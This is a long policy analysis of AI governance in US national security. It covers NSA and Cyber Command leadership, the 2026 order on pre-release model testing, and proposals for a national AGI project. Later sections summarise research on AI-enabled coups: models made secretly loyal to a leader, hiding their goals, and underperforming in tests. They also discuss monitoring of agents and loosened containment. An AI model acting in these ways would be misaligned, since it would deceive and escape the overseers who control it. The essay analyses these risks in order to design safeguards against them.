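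The best argument against moving the decision is that people who break into networks for a living are the best judges of a model that can do it. Senator Mark Warner said in June that Rudd had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Defense One. Warner's account is secondhand and leaves out how much help the model had. If it is roughly right, the government needed staff with access to those systems to learn this. A civilian agency could hardly have run the test alone, though it could have received the results and made the decision.

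### What the order and NSPM-11 leave open about attacks

The order neither authorises nor forbids Cyber Command to attack with an AI model. Most of its provisions are about defending networks. Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack illegally, but that doesn't cover properly authorised military operations. The rules for Cyber Command's attacks are in other laws and presidential orders, so Rudd presumably needs the same approvals to attack with an AI model as without one.

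Under section 3 of the order, the government's early access to a model is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use. These could limit what the government does with the model. A company might insist, for example, that officials only test it and not use it against a foreign network. The order sets no such condition, so any would have to come from an agreement between the company and the government.

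Three days after the order, Trump signed a broader directive for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its policy is to speed up the use of AI "across intelligence and warfighting domains" and give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". It doesn't mention Cyber Command or cyberattacks, but it applies to the whole Defense Department, so it covers Cyber Command's operations unless another rule excludes them.

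The memorandum gives the director of NSA several tasks, most of them shared with the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence:

- to help plan the computing resources that national security agencies need for AI, including highly secure facilities and a range for testing models
- to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft, for example by sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff
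- to start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models
- to write common methods for testing AI systems and a strategy for keeping them secure

The model exchanges matter most for the joint post. They are for uses that national security agencies share, and the memorandum also calls for AI tools that agencies customise or develop to support "multiple missions where possible". A model that NSA obtained for intelligence work could therefore reach Cyber Command as a matter of policy. A model that a company supplied only for testing before release ought to be different, because the company's conditions would still apply. Neither document covers how officials should keep the two kinds of access separate.

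NSPM-11 also makes it harder for companies to set conditions on the models they sell. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on some military uses. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One.

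The memorandum also places some limits on the government. It bars the use of AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and it holds commanders and directors responsible for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls the language on rights and privacy lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is harsh, but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the memorandum creates no new outside body to check whether Rudd complies.

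The public text may not be the whole policy. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, or by early September. Rules on using AI for cyberattacks would fit naturally there, so their absence from the public documents is weak evidence that no such rules exist.

### NSA and Cyber Command as users of AI

In August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. He said there were many conversations with industry but didn't name the companies. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it against classified networks. It isn't clear from Kosiba's remarks whether companies had begun to supply models under the order.

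The testing programme would not have covered "all" models anyway, because the White House had told developers earlier that month that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. NSA can download these once they are public, but it won't get the early access that the order offers for other models. This leaves a sizeable gap, because a criminal or a foreign government can change an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge.

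The New York Times reported in August that NSA was using Mythos experimentally, under special arrangements with Anthropic despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One's summary of the report. NSA is therefore judging how dangerous advanced models are while exploring how to use one against other countries. Finding a weakness is an early step in both spying and attacking, but no public report shows that Cyber Command has used Mythos in an attack.

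Kosiba said a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" that NSA's use of AI complied with the law. This commitment is useful, but such checks become harder when a model does in minutes what used to take an analyst a week.

Rudd's reorganisation of NSA will give AI its own mission centre. Matishak reported in September that the centre would have its own chief, and that a former NSA official expected all five new centres to be fully working by January 2027. Tailored Access Operations, NSA's elite hacking group, was expected to go to the global intelligence centre. The AI specialists and the hackers would then have different managers, but all would still answer to Rudd. It isn't publicly known whether the people who test companies' models will work separately from those who use models for spying.

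Cyber Command started later, but its request for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). Congress may provide a different amount. The budget documents say the command needs AI to process large volumes of data, identify malicious activity and respond "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Most of this sounds defensive, but software that searches data quickly would also help an attacker choose targets.

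The command may have trouble spending the money well. It created the post of chief AI officer only in 2025, and the second person to hold it, Ronzelle Green, was appointed in September 2026. NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023, but current and former officials told Matishak they weren't sure who was in charge of AI at Cyber Command. One command official said everyone there was "doing their own 'home brew' thing".

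This could revive the old complaint that Cyber Command won't build its own tools while it can borrow NSA's. If NSA gets the best models first and has the staff to adapt them, the command will be tempted to borrow those too. But both organisations can buy models from the same companies, so the command needs NSA mainly for the skill and secret data that make the models useful.

### Clayton's three jobs

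Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became director of national intelligence in the summer of 2026. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force named after his preferred term for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it was meant to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence and put the interests of the American people first. The task force was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

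According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. That period therefore ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other research that could be misused, and risks from models that no one can control or be held accountable for.

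Three other officials lead the task force with Clayton. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how they divided the work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is responsible for a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, leads on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads on law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director were to run a working group on the White House accord, a set of safety promises that leading AI companies made in September.

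The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders still warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Clayton can't punish a company that ignores the warning. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

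It has since obtained some firmer promises. On 3 December, its leaders and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including one at the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord itself provides no legal penalty if a company misses a deadline.

Clayton got a third job in November, as acting national cyber director. Sean Cairncross was leaving the post, and *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him on an acting basis. Days later, Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post, and Clayton became acting director until the Senate confirms her (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also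 taking charge of cyber policy*).

As acting cyber director, Clayton advises the president and coordinates policy across the government, but he commands no forces. The 2004 ban on running another intelligence agency doesn't cover his White House jobs.

Clayton's combination of posts affects the checks on Rudd. Before Rudd decides that a model is covered, he has to consult the national cyber director. For now that is Clayton, who also oversees NSA's spying. Clayton may be harder to ignore than Cairncross was, because Rudd already answers to him for intelligence. But until Davies is confirmed, there is one fewer person who could offer Rudd a view from outside the intelligence agencies.

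NSPM-11 creates a similar overlap. The director of national intelligence helps to write the government's AI security strategy and testing methods, and the national cyber director reviews them before publication. Both documents were due in early October, before Clayton held both posts. If they were late, or need revising before Davies takes over, Clayton could be reviewing work that his own office helped to write.

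Some people may object to an intelligence chief leading domestic policy. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a bill that would state that the director of national intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The bill probably wouldn't prevent Clayton from leading a task force that advises and negotiates, but it would make it harder for him to take over the enforcement work that the FTC and the Justice Department now do.

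Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that Clayton had "mostly positive marks" in Washington two weeks after his appointment, though that was too early to judge results. His experience may help if the companies set up a body to regulate themselves. Vinh Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to encourage this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen points out that Clayton oversaw a similar body for the financial industry.

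### Secret expertise and public testing

The case for giving this work to intelligence officials rests on expertise, secrecy and speed. NSA has long experience of breaking into networks and defending them. It can test a model against classified systems without revealing their weaknesses, and keep the details of a dangerous hacking technique from criminals. A single official can also decide faster than a committee, which matters if the government has only 30 days with a model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the order because AI had become the most powerful tool for strengthening American networks, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing*. His argument supports using AI for defence, but not having NSA's director decide which models are covered.

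Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a company can't refuse the label, even though it can refuse to share its model. NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its results, but the order gives it no right to them and no way to appeal if it thinks NSA has made a mistake.

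A mistaken label would do limited harm for now, because the order attaches no duties to it. The harm would grow if officials used the label for other purposes, such as deciding which models need export controls. A company would then have good reason to demand an appeal, and a small panel with security clearances could hear it without making the benchmark public.

Budd's letter also raises the worry that the government will publish less about what it finds. In May 2026 companies agreed to share models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. In June Budd wrote about press reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The letter relies on those reports, and nothing in the order requires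 CAISI to stop publishing, but the timing made people wonder whether secret testing at NSA would replace public testing elsewhere.

NSA could keep the details of its hacking tests secret while CAISI published results on other risks, along with a general account of how many models NSA had tested and covered. Nguyen wants the task force to use an institution such as Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to help decide which risks the industry's safety standards should measure. His proposal concerns those standards, but it would suit NSA's benchmark too. Such institutions can employ people with security clearances, and they don't command forces that would benefit from the models they test.

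## What proposals for a national AGI project say about who commands it

Rudd and Clayton influence AI policy, but neither builds AI models. The leader of a national AGI project would build them, or direct the companies that did, and could hold other powers as well. That leader could have up to five roles:

- building the system, including deciding what to train and when
- judging its safety, including deciding whether people have enough control over a model to train it further or use it
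- using it for intelligence, for example to read a foreign government's messages
- using it in operations, for example to shut down that government's air defences
- controlling who may know what the system can do and how officials are using it

A person with all five could build a system, declare it safe, spy and attack with it, and decide how much Congress learned. The two best-known calls for an American project, both from 2024, leave open whether anyone should have that much power.

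### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government could work with the companies as the Defense Department works with Boeing, or form a joint venture that was "functionally a project of the national security state", without having to nationalise them.

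*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, reports that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions. Some of his deadlines have not passed yet, and his case for government command doesn't depend on the dates.

Aschenbrenner believes democratic governments should control the armed forces. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. He therefore argues that a company's chief executive should not command it, and that one who did might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts the government more because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for hundreds of years, whereas the special arrangements for governing AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

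He also gives a reason for bringing several kinds of decision together. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of whether a new model is under control give unclear results, and officials could delay the next training run by three months to learn more. But intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. Somebody has to weigh the two dangers quickly. That is a good argument for having one person see both the test results and the intelligence, but it doesn't show that the same person should run the tests or the spying.

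Aschenbrenner says the leader must build AGI fast, get industry to make hundreds of millions of chips, keep out spies, fend off attacks, and stop the AI systems from escaping human control. The leader must also use those systems to develop new technology and rapidly remake US forces. The leader would therefore be responsible for both building the system and keeping it secret and safe, and would have at least some part in military operations.

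But he doesn't specify who would appoint or dismiss the leader, whom the leader would answer to, who could overrule the leader on safety, or whether the leader could order an attack. He suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, because neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He also thinks allies could act as a check, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into what a sensible chain of command would look like.

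This gap weakens his case for trusting the government. In a footnote, he argues that a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help to stage a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. A government leader with a mostly automated staff wouldn't need much help either, and generals can refuse illegal orders only if those orders have to go through them.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

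The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, endorsed a similar idea in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The report also recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a project at the front of the queue for materials and equipment.

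The recommendation doesn't name a leader for the programme or a department to run it, and it doesn't mention safety tests or who would use the system. The commissioners were more specific elsewhere on the same list, where they asked for a task force on export controls. It would have its own budget and staff, report to the national security adviser, and include people from five departments and the intelligence agencies.

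The commissioners may have left this out only to be brief, since Congress would have to write the details into law. But if the law were just as brief, a president could give one official all five roles without departing from anything the commissioners asked for.

### Several signatures on the biggest decisions

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI risks, gave more thought to command in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed AI researchers, intelligence officers and nuclear weapons specialists, and published their findings with some passages blacked out.

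If one department has to oversee the project, they think it should probably be the Department of Energy, with support from Cyber Command, NSA, the CIA and others. The Department of Energy is neither a spy agency nor a military command. Most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The government would instead supervise the work and closely monitor security, control of the AI, and the chain of command.

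Harris and Harris want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to sign off on major decisions. Suppose the head of strategy wants to start a training run at once because China is catching up, but the head of control has found that the current model deceives its testers. The run would have to wait until both agreed. Harris and Harris want the process to be balanced and fast, but they don't explain how to settle a deadlock. They also leave open how many people should sign and which decisions count as major.

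One proposal would give the project an ombudsman for AI control, an idea suggested by a former senior intelligence executive. The ombudsman would be a full-time technical expert with some authority over what the project develops and deploys. They would report directly to the project's leadership, so warnings would reach the top without middle managers softening them. But a leader who disliked a warning might be able to ignore it, depending on how much authority the ombudsman had.

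That could easily happen, because they think the project must carry out offensive operations from the start. A rival could sabotage its main data centre and force researchers to move to a less secure one, where the model would be easier to steal. They conclude that defences alone can't protect the model, so the project needs a team that also attacks its adversaries. They note that the project might loosen the barriers that keep an AI system inside a closed environment so that it could help with cyberattacks. A leader who wanted the attack would then have a reason to play down the danger of loosening them.

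Their argument supports close cooperation between the project and the people who carry out attacks. It doesn't require the project's leader to command those people, since an existing military command could do that. The public version leaves open who would command them.

Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as their model. They point out that base commanders or similar officers can, in some circumstances and subject to additional checks, launch nuclear weapons so that the country can respond quickly. An AGI project could likewise let operators make a narrow set of urgent decisions and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters. They recognise that the comparison is limited, because someone who controls a nuclear weapon can choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone who controls an AI system can ask it for almost anything. The project would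 therefore need a way to check the instructions people gave the system.

They accept that only a small group can know the project's main secrets. To keep the leader from becoming the only source of information, they want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers. Researchers would also have a duty to report problems, and legal protection when they do. They write that some AI companies already use their policy staff to filter what the government hears.

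### How one leader could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case against giving one person control of an AGI project. It describes three ways in which a small group or a single person could take over a country using AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

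One way to seize power with AI is to make AI systems openly loyal to a single person. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but a leader could replace them with obedient AI systems. AI systems could become loyal to one person without anyone plotting it. Suppose that, during a crisis, the armed forces rush to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the president, and nobody decides which comes first. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order from the president.

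A project's leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him. He would first replace the human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tell those systems to train the next generation to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. That generation would do the same to its successors, and years later the armed forces would install the descendants in drones and communication networks. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical work. They worry that AI will eventually do that work.

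The leader could also keep the most powerful systems for himself. Rising costs or a government takeover might leave only one or two leading projects. Officials would then restrict access to the most dangerous models for good security reasons, but the leader might claim an exemption. If a model were secretly loyal to him, he could have it perform badly in tests so that outsiders underestimated it. He could use its full abilities to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political takeover.

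The paper combines all three in an imagined "Project Prometheus", in which the US government puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge of all advanced AI development in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. When the president tries to escalate a war, Reeves sends military robots to surround the White House.

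Reeves never has formal authority over the armed forces. He gains control of them because he builds the systems they use, and no outsider knows enough to find the hidden loyalty. Keeping the project's leader out of military operations would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of coup. Someone independent would also have to test the systems.

A lot would have to go wrong for the story to happen. For example, the armed forces would have to rely on one supplier, and every outside test would have to fail. The April 2025 paper also said that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then, and that loyal systems were mainly dangerous once governments or armed forces used them widely. The hacking part now looks less far off, if Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours is roughly right.

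The argument has some historical support. The authors cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as other forces didn't intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies, which they attribute partly to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions. They fear automation would remove that protection.

### Dividing the leader's power

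Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would stop one person from combining these roles. They want different human teams to write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data, and train the model, with several people reviewing the code. Inserting a hidden loyalty would be much harder for someone on one team than for a leader who could influence every stage.

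Independent auditors with full access to a model's inner workings and training data would judge whether it had hidden loyalties. The armed forces would buy AI from several projects, so that one corrupted supplier couldn't control them all. No individual could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

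They would also limit what only the leader knows. Officials, auditors and legislators from all the major parties would learn what the project's models could do. When a model became very good at hacking, the people defending critical systems would get it first, and the project's own defenders shouldn't include its executives.

They suggest that the legislature could approve the appointment and removal of the project's top leaders. Requiring its approval for removals would protect a leader who had refused an improper order, but also one who was abusing the job. American courts would probably reject this requirement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that presidents can dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent. They also suggest requiring several top officials to approve especially serious decisions, which would be easier to adopt.

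These safeguards slow the work down by adding reviews, and they make secrets easier for China to steal by sharing them with auditors and legislators. The proposal accepts that some military and hacking abilities must stay secret from the public, but would still disclose them to several trusted bodies. That seems a reasonable compromise, though the proposal doesn't show how large the group could become before leaks were likely.

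They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They answer that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards that prevent the opportunity could stop most attempts. This is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a leader who plans ahead.

### One project or several

A government could have a single AGI project and still divide the five roles among different people, or it could leave the work to several companies, each with one very powerful boss. But the number of projects affects how much wrongdoing any one leader can get away with, because rivals can expose it.

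Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to finish first. But China might respond by speeding up, and competition can also push companies to show that their products are safe.

A single project would probably make models harder to steal, because there would be fewer systems to protect and more government help. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and with more effort. Hadshar and Davidson think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

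They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to spot misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to others. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can give one project more attention than several. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure it would be good.

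They think a single project could have internal checks and could let many companies sell services based on its models. But a government can cancel a policy more easily than it can get rid of established competitors. This is a good reason to doubt safeguards that depend only on policy, though it is weaker if the government can force those competitors to merge, as it might in a crisis.

A serious objection to having several projects is that each one is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. If that danger is much greater than the danger of a coup, one careful project might be safer than several competing ones. It would still need someone independent of its leader to judge its safety.

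Competing projects help most with judging safety, because experts at one company can test another company's model. They do less to limit how the government uses AI, since a president could buy models from every company and give them all to the same officer.

Several governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and one part, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work it doesn't plan to continue. A joint project could stop one country's leader from controlling AGI alone, but the governments would still have to decide who ran the project and what that person could do.

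### Which roles each proposal joins

| Role | Aschenbrenner | The commission | Harris and Harris | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system | The project's leader | No leader named | Probably companies, with the Energy Department supervising | Separate teams for each stage |
| Judging its safety | The leader, with no independent judge named | No provision | A separate leader for control, plus an ombudsman | Independent auditors |
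| Using it for intelligence | Unclear | No provision | Unclear, though intelligence agencies support the project | No separate rule |
| Using it in operations | The leader helps to remake US forces, but authority to attack is unclear | No provision | Part of the project from the start, with no commander named | Several people approve large operations |
| Controlling who may know | The leader protects the secrets | No provision | A small group, but overseers can question researchers | Shared among officials, legislators and auditors |

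Aschenbrenner gives the most roles to one leader, while Davidson and colleagues divide them most thoroughly. Harris and Harris separate building the AGI from judging its safety, but they tie the project closely to offensive operations.

None of these authors considers whether the person who uses the system for intelligence should also command operations with it, or cites the joint leadership of NSA and Cyber Command as a precedent when discussing command. Their comparisons are mostly to nuclear weapons, which don't raise the intelligence gain/loss question that cyberattacks do. Harris and Harris come closest when they consider loosening an AI system's containment to help with a cyberattack, but the downside they have in mind is losing control of the AI.

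## How far the cyber case carries over to AGI

A government might put one person in charge of an AGI project for the same reason that Gates put one officer in charge of NSA and Cyber Command, so that a new organisation could get help from an older one. Officials might add that they would divide the job once the project had matured. The cyber case suggests an argument for doubting them:

1. Officials expected NSA and Cyber Command to share a leader only for a time, but the two have now shared one for sixteen years.
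2. The arrangement lasted largely because the two organisations shared tools, worked in secret and needed to act fast, and because Cyber Command grew up inside NSA.
3. An AGI project that used one model for both spying and attacking would have the same features.
4. So an AGI project that began under one leader would probably stay under one leader.

Suppose one director leads an AGI project with two parts. One side trains the model and uses it to gather intelligence, while an operating arm uses the model to attack foreign networks. A split would give the operating arm its own head.

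### How temporary the joint post was

The history in the argument is mostly right. DefenseScoop and Chesney both report that people at first expected the arrangement to be temporary. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) still called its future a "perennial question". Experts thought Haugh's dismissal would make a split easier, according to Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* (2025), but the administration dropped the idea within months.

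People expected the joint post to be temporary, but Gates's order set no end date. The cyber case therefore provides little evidence about a joint post with a written end date or a successor already waiting. Clayton's leadership of the White House cyber office is a closer example. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a temporary assignment while Davies seeks Senate confirmation. If the Senate confirms her, Clayton will lose the post without anyone having to decide to remove him.

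The joint post may also have lasted because it worked. Dunford's group thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An AGI project might keep one leader for an equally good reason, in which case the forecast that it would do so would be correct but would not be a reason for concern.

### What an AGI project would have in common with Fort Meade

NSA could "lend" Cyber Command its teams, tools and access, as The Cipher Brief puts it. In an AGI project, the two sides would share even more, because both would use the same model for much of their work.

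But officials can copy a model. If NSA lends Cyber Command its access to a server and Cyber Command wipes the server, NSA loses that access. A project that gives its operating arm a copy of the model still has the original. This could make it easier at first to separate the two. But the copy would fall behind when the project trained a better model, and every extra copy would give foreign spies another target. The two sides would also compete for computer chips, which are much harder to duplicate than a model.

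Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the operating arm was ready to separate. Private companies already have this problem. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government project would have stronger reasons for secrecy and might not allow even those disclosures.

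An AGI project would probably face more pressure for speed than Fort Meade. Sutton (2026) told a House committee in April that "first movers" who adopt AI rapidly will gain an advantage over "fast followers". An official who believes this will not want to spend months reorganising while a rival is training its next model, which will nearly always be the case.

NSA's new AI mission centre is the closest current example of a new organisation growing inside an old one. It isn't an AGI project, but if it became the core of one, the project would start under the person who leads both NSA and Cyber Command, even if nobody had considered whether it should.

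These similarities make the forecast plausible, but the joint post also survived partly because officials could put off a split without explaining why. Congress gave them that freedom when it wrote the certification rule, and it could write a different rule for an AGI project.

### Staff who can refuse

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Cyber Command needs thousands of people, who come to it through four service components, each with its own commander. An improper order would have to pass through many people, some of whom could refuse it, ask a lawyer or tell Congress. There is no public example of this at Cyber Command, so outsiders don't know how well the check works, but a commander who planned something illegal would have to worry about it.

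AI agents could do much of this work instead. Like Davidson and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation would weaken this check.

One person's judgment mattered in September 1983, when Soviet computers showed five American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's job was to notify his leaders of incoming missiles, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts the case and raises the question of whether a military AI system could be allowed to disobey in the same way.

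Designers can make AI systems refuse certain commands, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes, although people disagree about which orders a subordinate should refuse. An AI system might even refuse more reliably than a frightened junior officer. Developers can also screen what their agents do. Anthropic screens every action its research agents take before they carry it out, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. In August 2026 the company blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

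If the same director trains the model and commands the attacks, he decides what the model refuses and what the screening blocks, so he controls the safeguards that are supposed to restrain him. A separate head of the operating arm could not retrain the model to accept an improper order. Splitting the two jobs would therefore provide a check in an AGI project that it doesn't provide at Fort Meade, where the staff decide for themselves what to refuse.

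Automation could also make a split easier. An operating arm with thousands of capable AI agents wouldn't have Cyber Command's shortage of skilled people. A single leader might be more dangerous in an AGI project than in the cyber case, and staffing would be a weaker reason to keep one.

### Superiors, effects and suppliers

The officer who leads NSA and Cyber Command answers to the secretary of defense and the president. An AGI project's director could have the same superiors, but they would be a weaker check if they had to rely on the project's own model to understand what the director was doing.

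Cyber Command's publicly known attacks, such as Glowing Symphony, have had modest effects. Nobody could have taken over a country with the tools Rogers had in 2016, so the lack of any known political misuse since 2010 is weak evidence of how a director with a far more powerful system would behave. The greater danger might make Congress less willing to tolerate a joint head, but it might also make that head harder to remove.

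The most important difference for the forecast is that an AGI project would build the systems it uses, with help from those it has already built. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, but distinguishes this from a future system that could design its successor by itself. In a national project that worked this way, the side that trained the models would keep improving its own tools, and the operating arm would depend on it for every new version.

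Cyber Command has alternatives to NSA because it can pay contractors to develop tools. An operating arm could likewise buy models from several companies if those models were as good as the government's. If the government merged those companies into one project, the operating arm would have no other supplier. The forecast is therefore much more convincing for a single national project than for a government that uses several private suppliers.

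### Six years and six months

Trump's officials reportedly believed that splitting NSA and Cyber Command would take up to six years. AI research can change a great deal in six months. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. (Reuters gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

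Suppose a government had begun a six-year split of an AGI project in February 2026. If the project's work had changed as Anthropic's did, people would have led almost all the research at the start, and AI would have led a quarter of it by August, when the split was one-twelfth of the way through. Any judgment about which staff and systems each side needed would soon be out of date.

The 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the research alone. Two data points are also too few to project the share for 2032. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

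Faster AI might also shorten the time a split takes. Agents could rewrite the software that connects shared systems, or write the code for a second set of servers while officials were still negotiating over office space. Leaders can also reorganise quickly when they want to. Matishak reported that Rudd gave NSA 30 days to put its new structure in place, and that Rudd and his deputy knew this would "break things". But that reorganisation left Rudd in charge of all the pieces. Dividing authority between two people is harder, because one of them has to give some up.

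The six-year estimate may well be wrong for an AGI project. But even if splitting the job between two leaders took only two years, the project would probably go through several models in that time, so a government that wants two leaders should appoint them at the start.

### The certification conditions, rewritten

Congress could try to make a split safe by copying the conditions it set for splitting NSA and Cyber Command. Nobody has proposed such a law for AGI, so the version below is hypothetical. It covers the same subjects as the six conditions, as Congress amended them in 2019.

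| Subject | Invented condition for an AGI project | Could an operating arm that relies on the project's model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The arm runs the model in its own data centre, which the project's director can't switch off | Yes, with enough money and chips |
| Command and deconfliction | Written rules settle who gets computing time and whether an attack is worth the lost intelligence | Yes, probably within months |
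| Tools and access | The arm can buy or build models good enough for its missions without the project | Never, if only the project can train such models |
| Intelligence and preparation | The arm can find and keep its own way into foreign networks | Yes, until its copy of the model falls too far behind |
| Training and testing | Independent experts can check each model for faults and hidden loyalties before the arm uses it | Only if the project gives them full access |
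| A ready force | The arm's people and current AI agents have shown that they can carry out every mission | Yes, but they must show it again with each new model |

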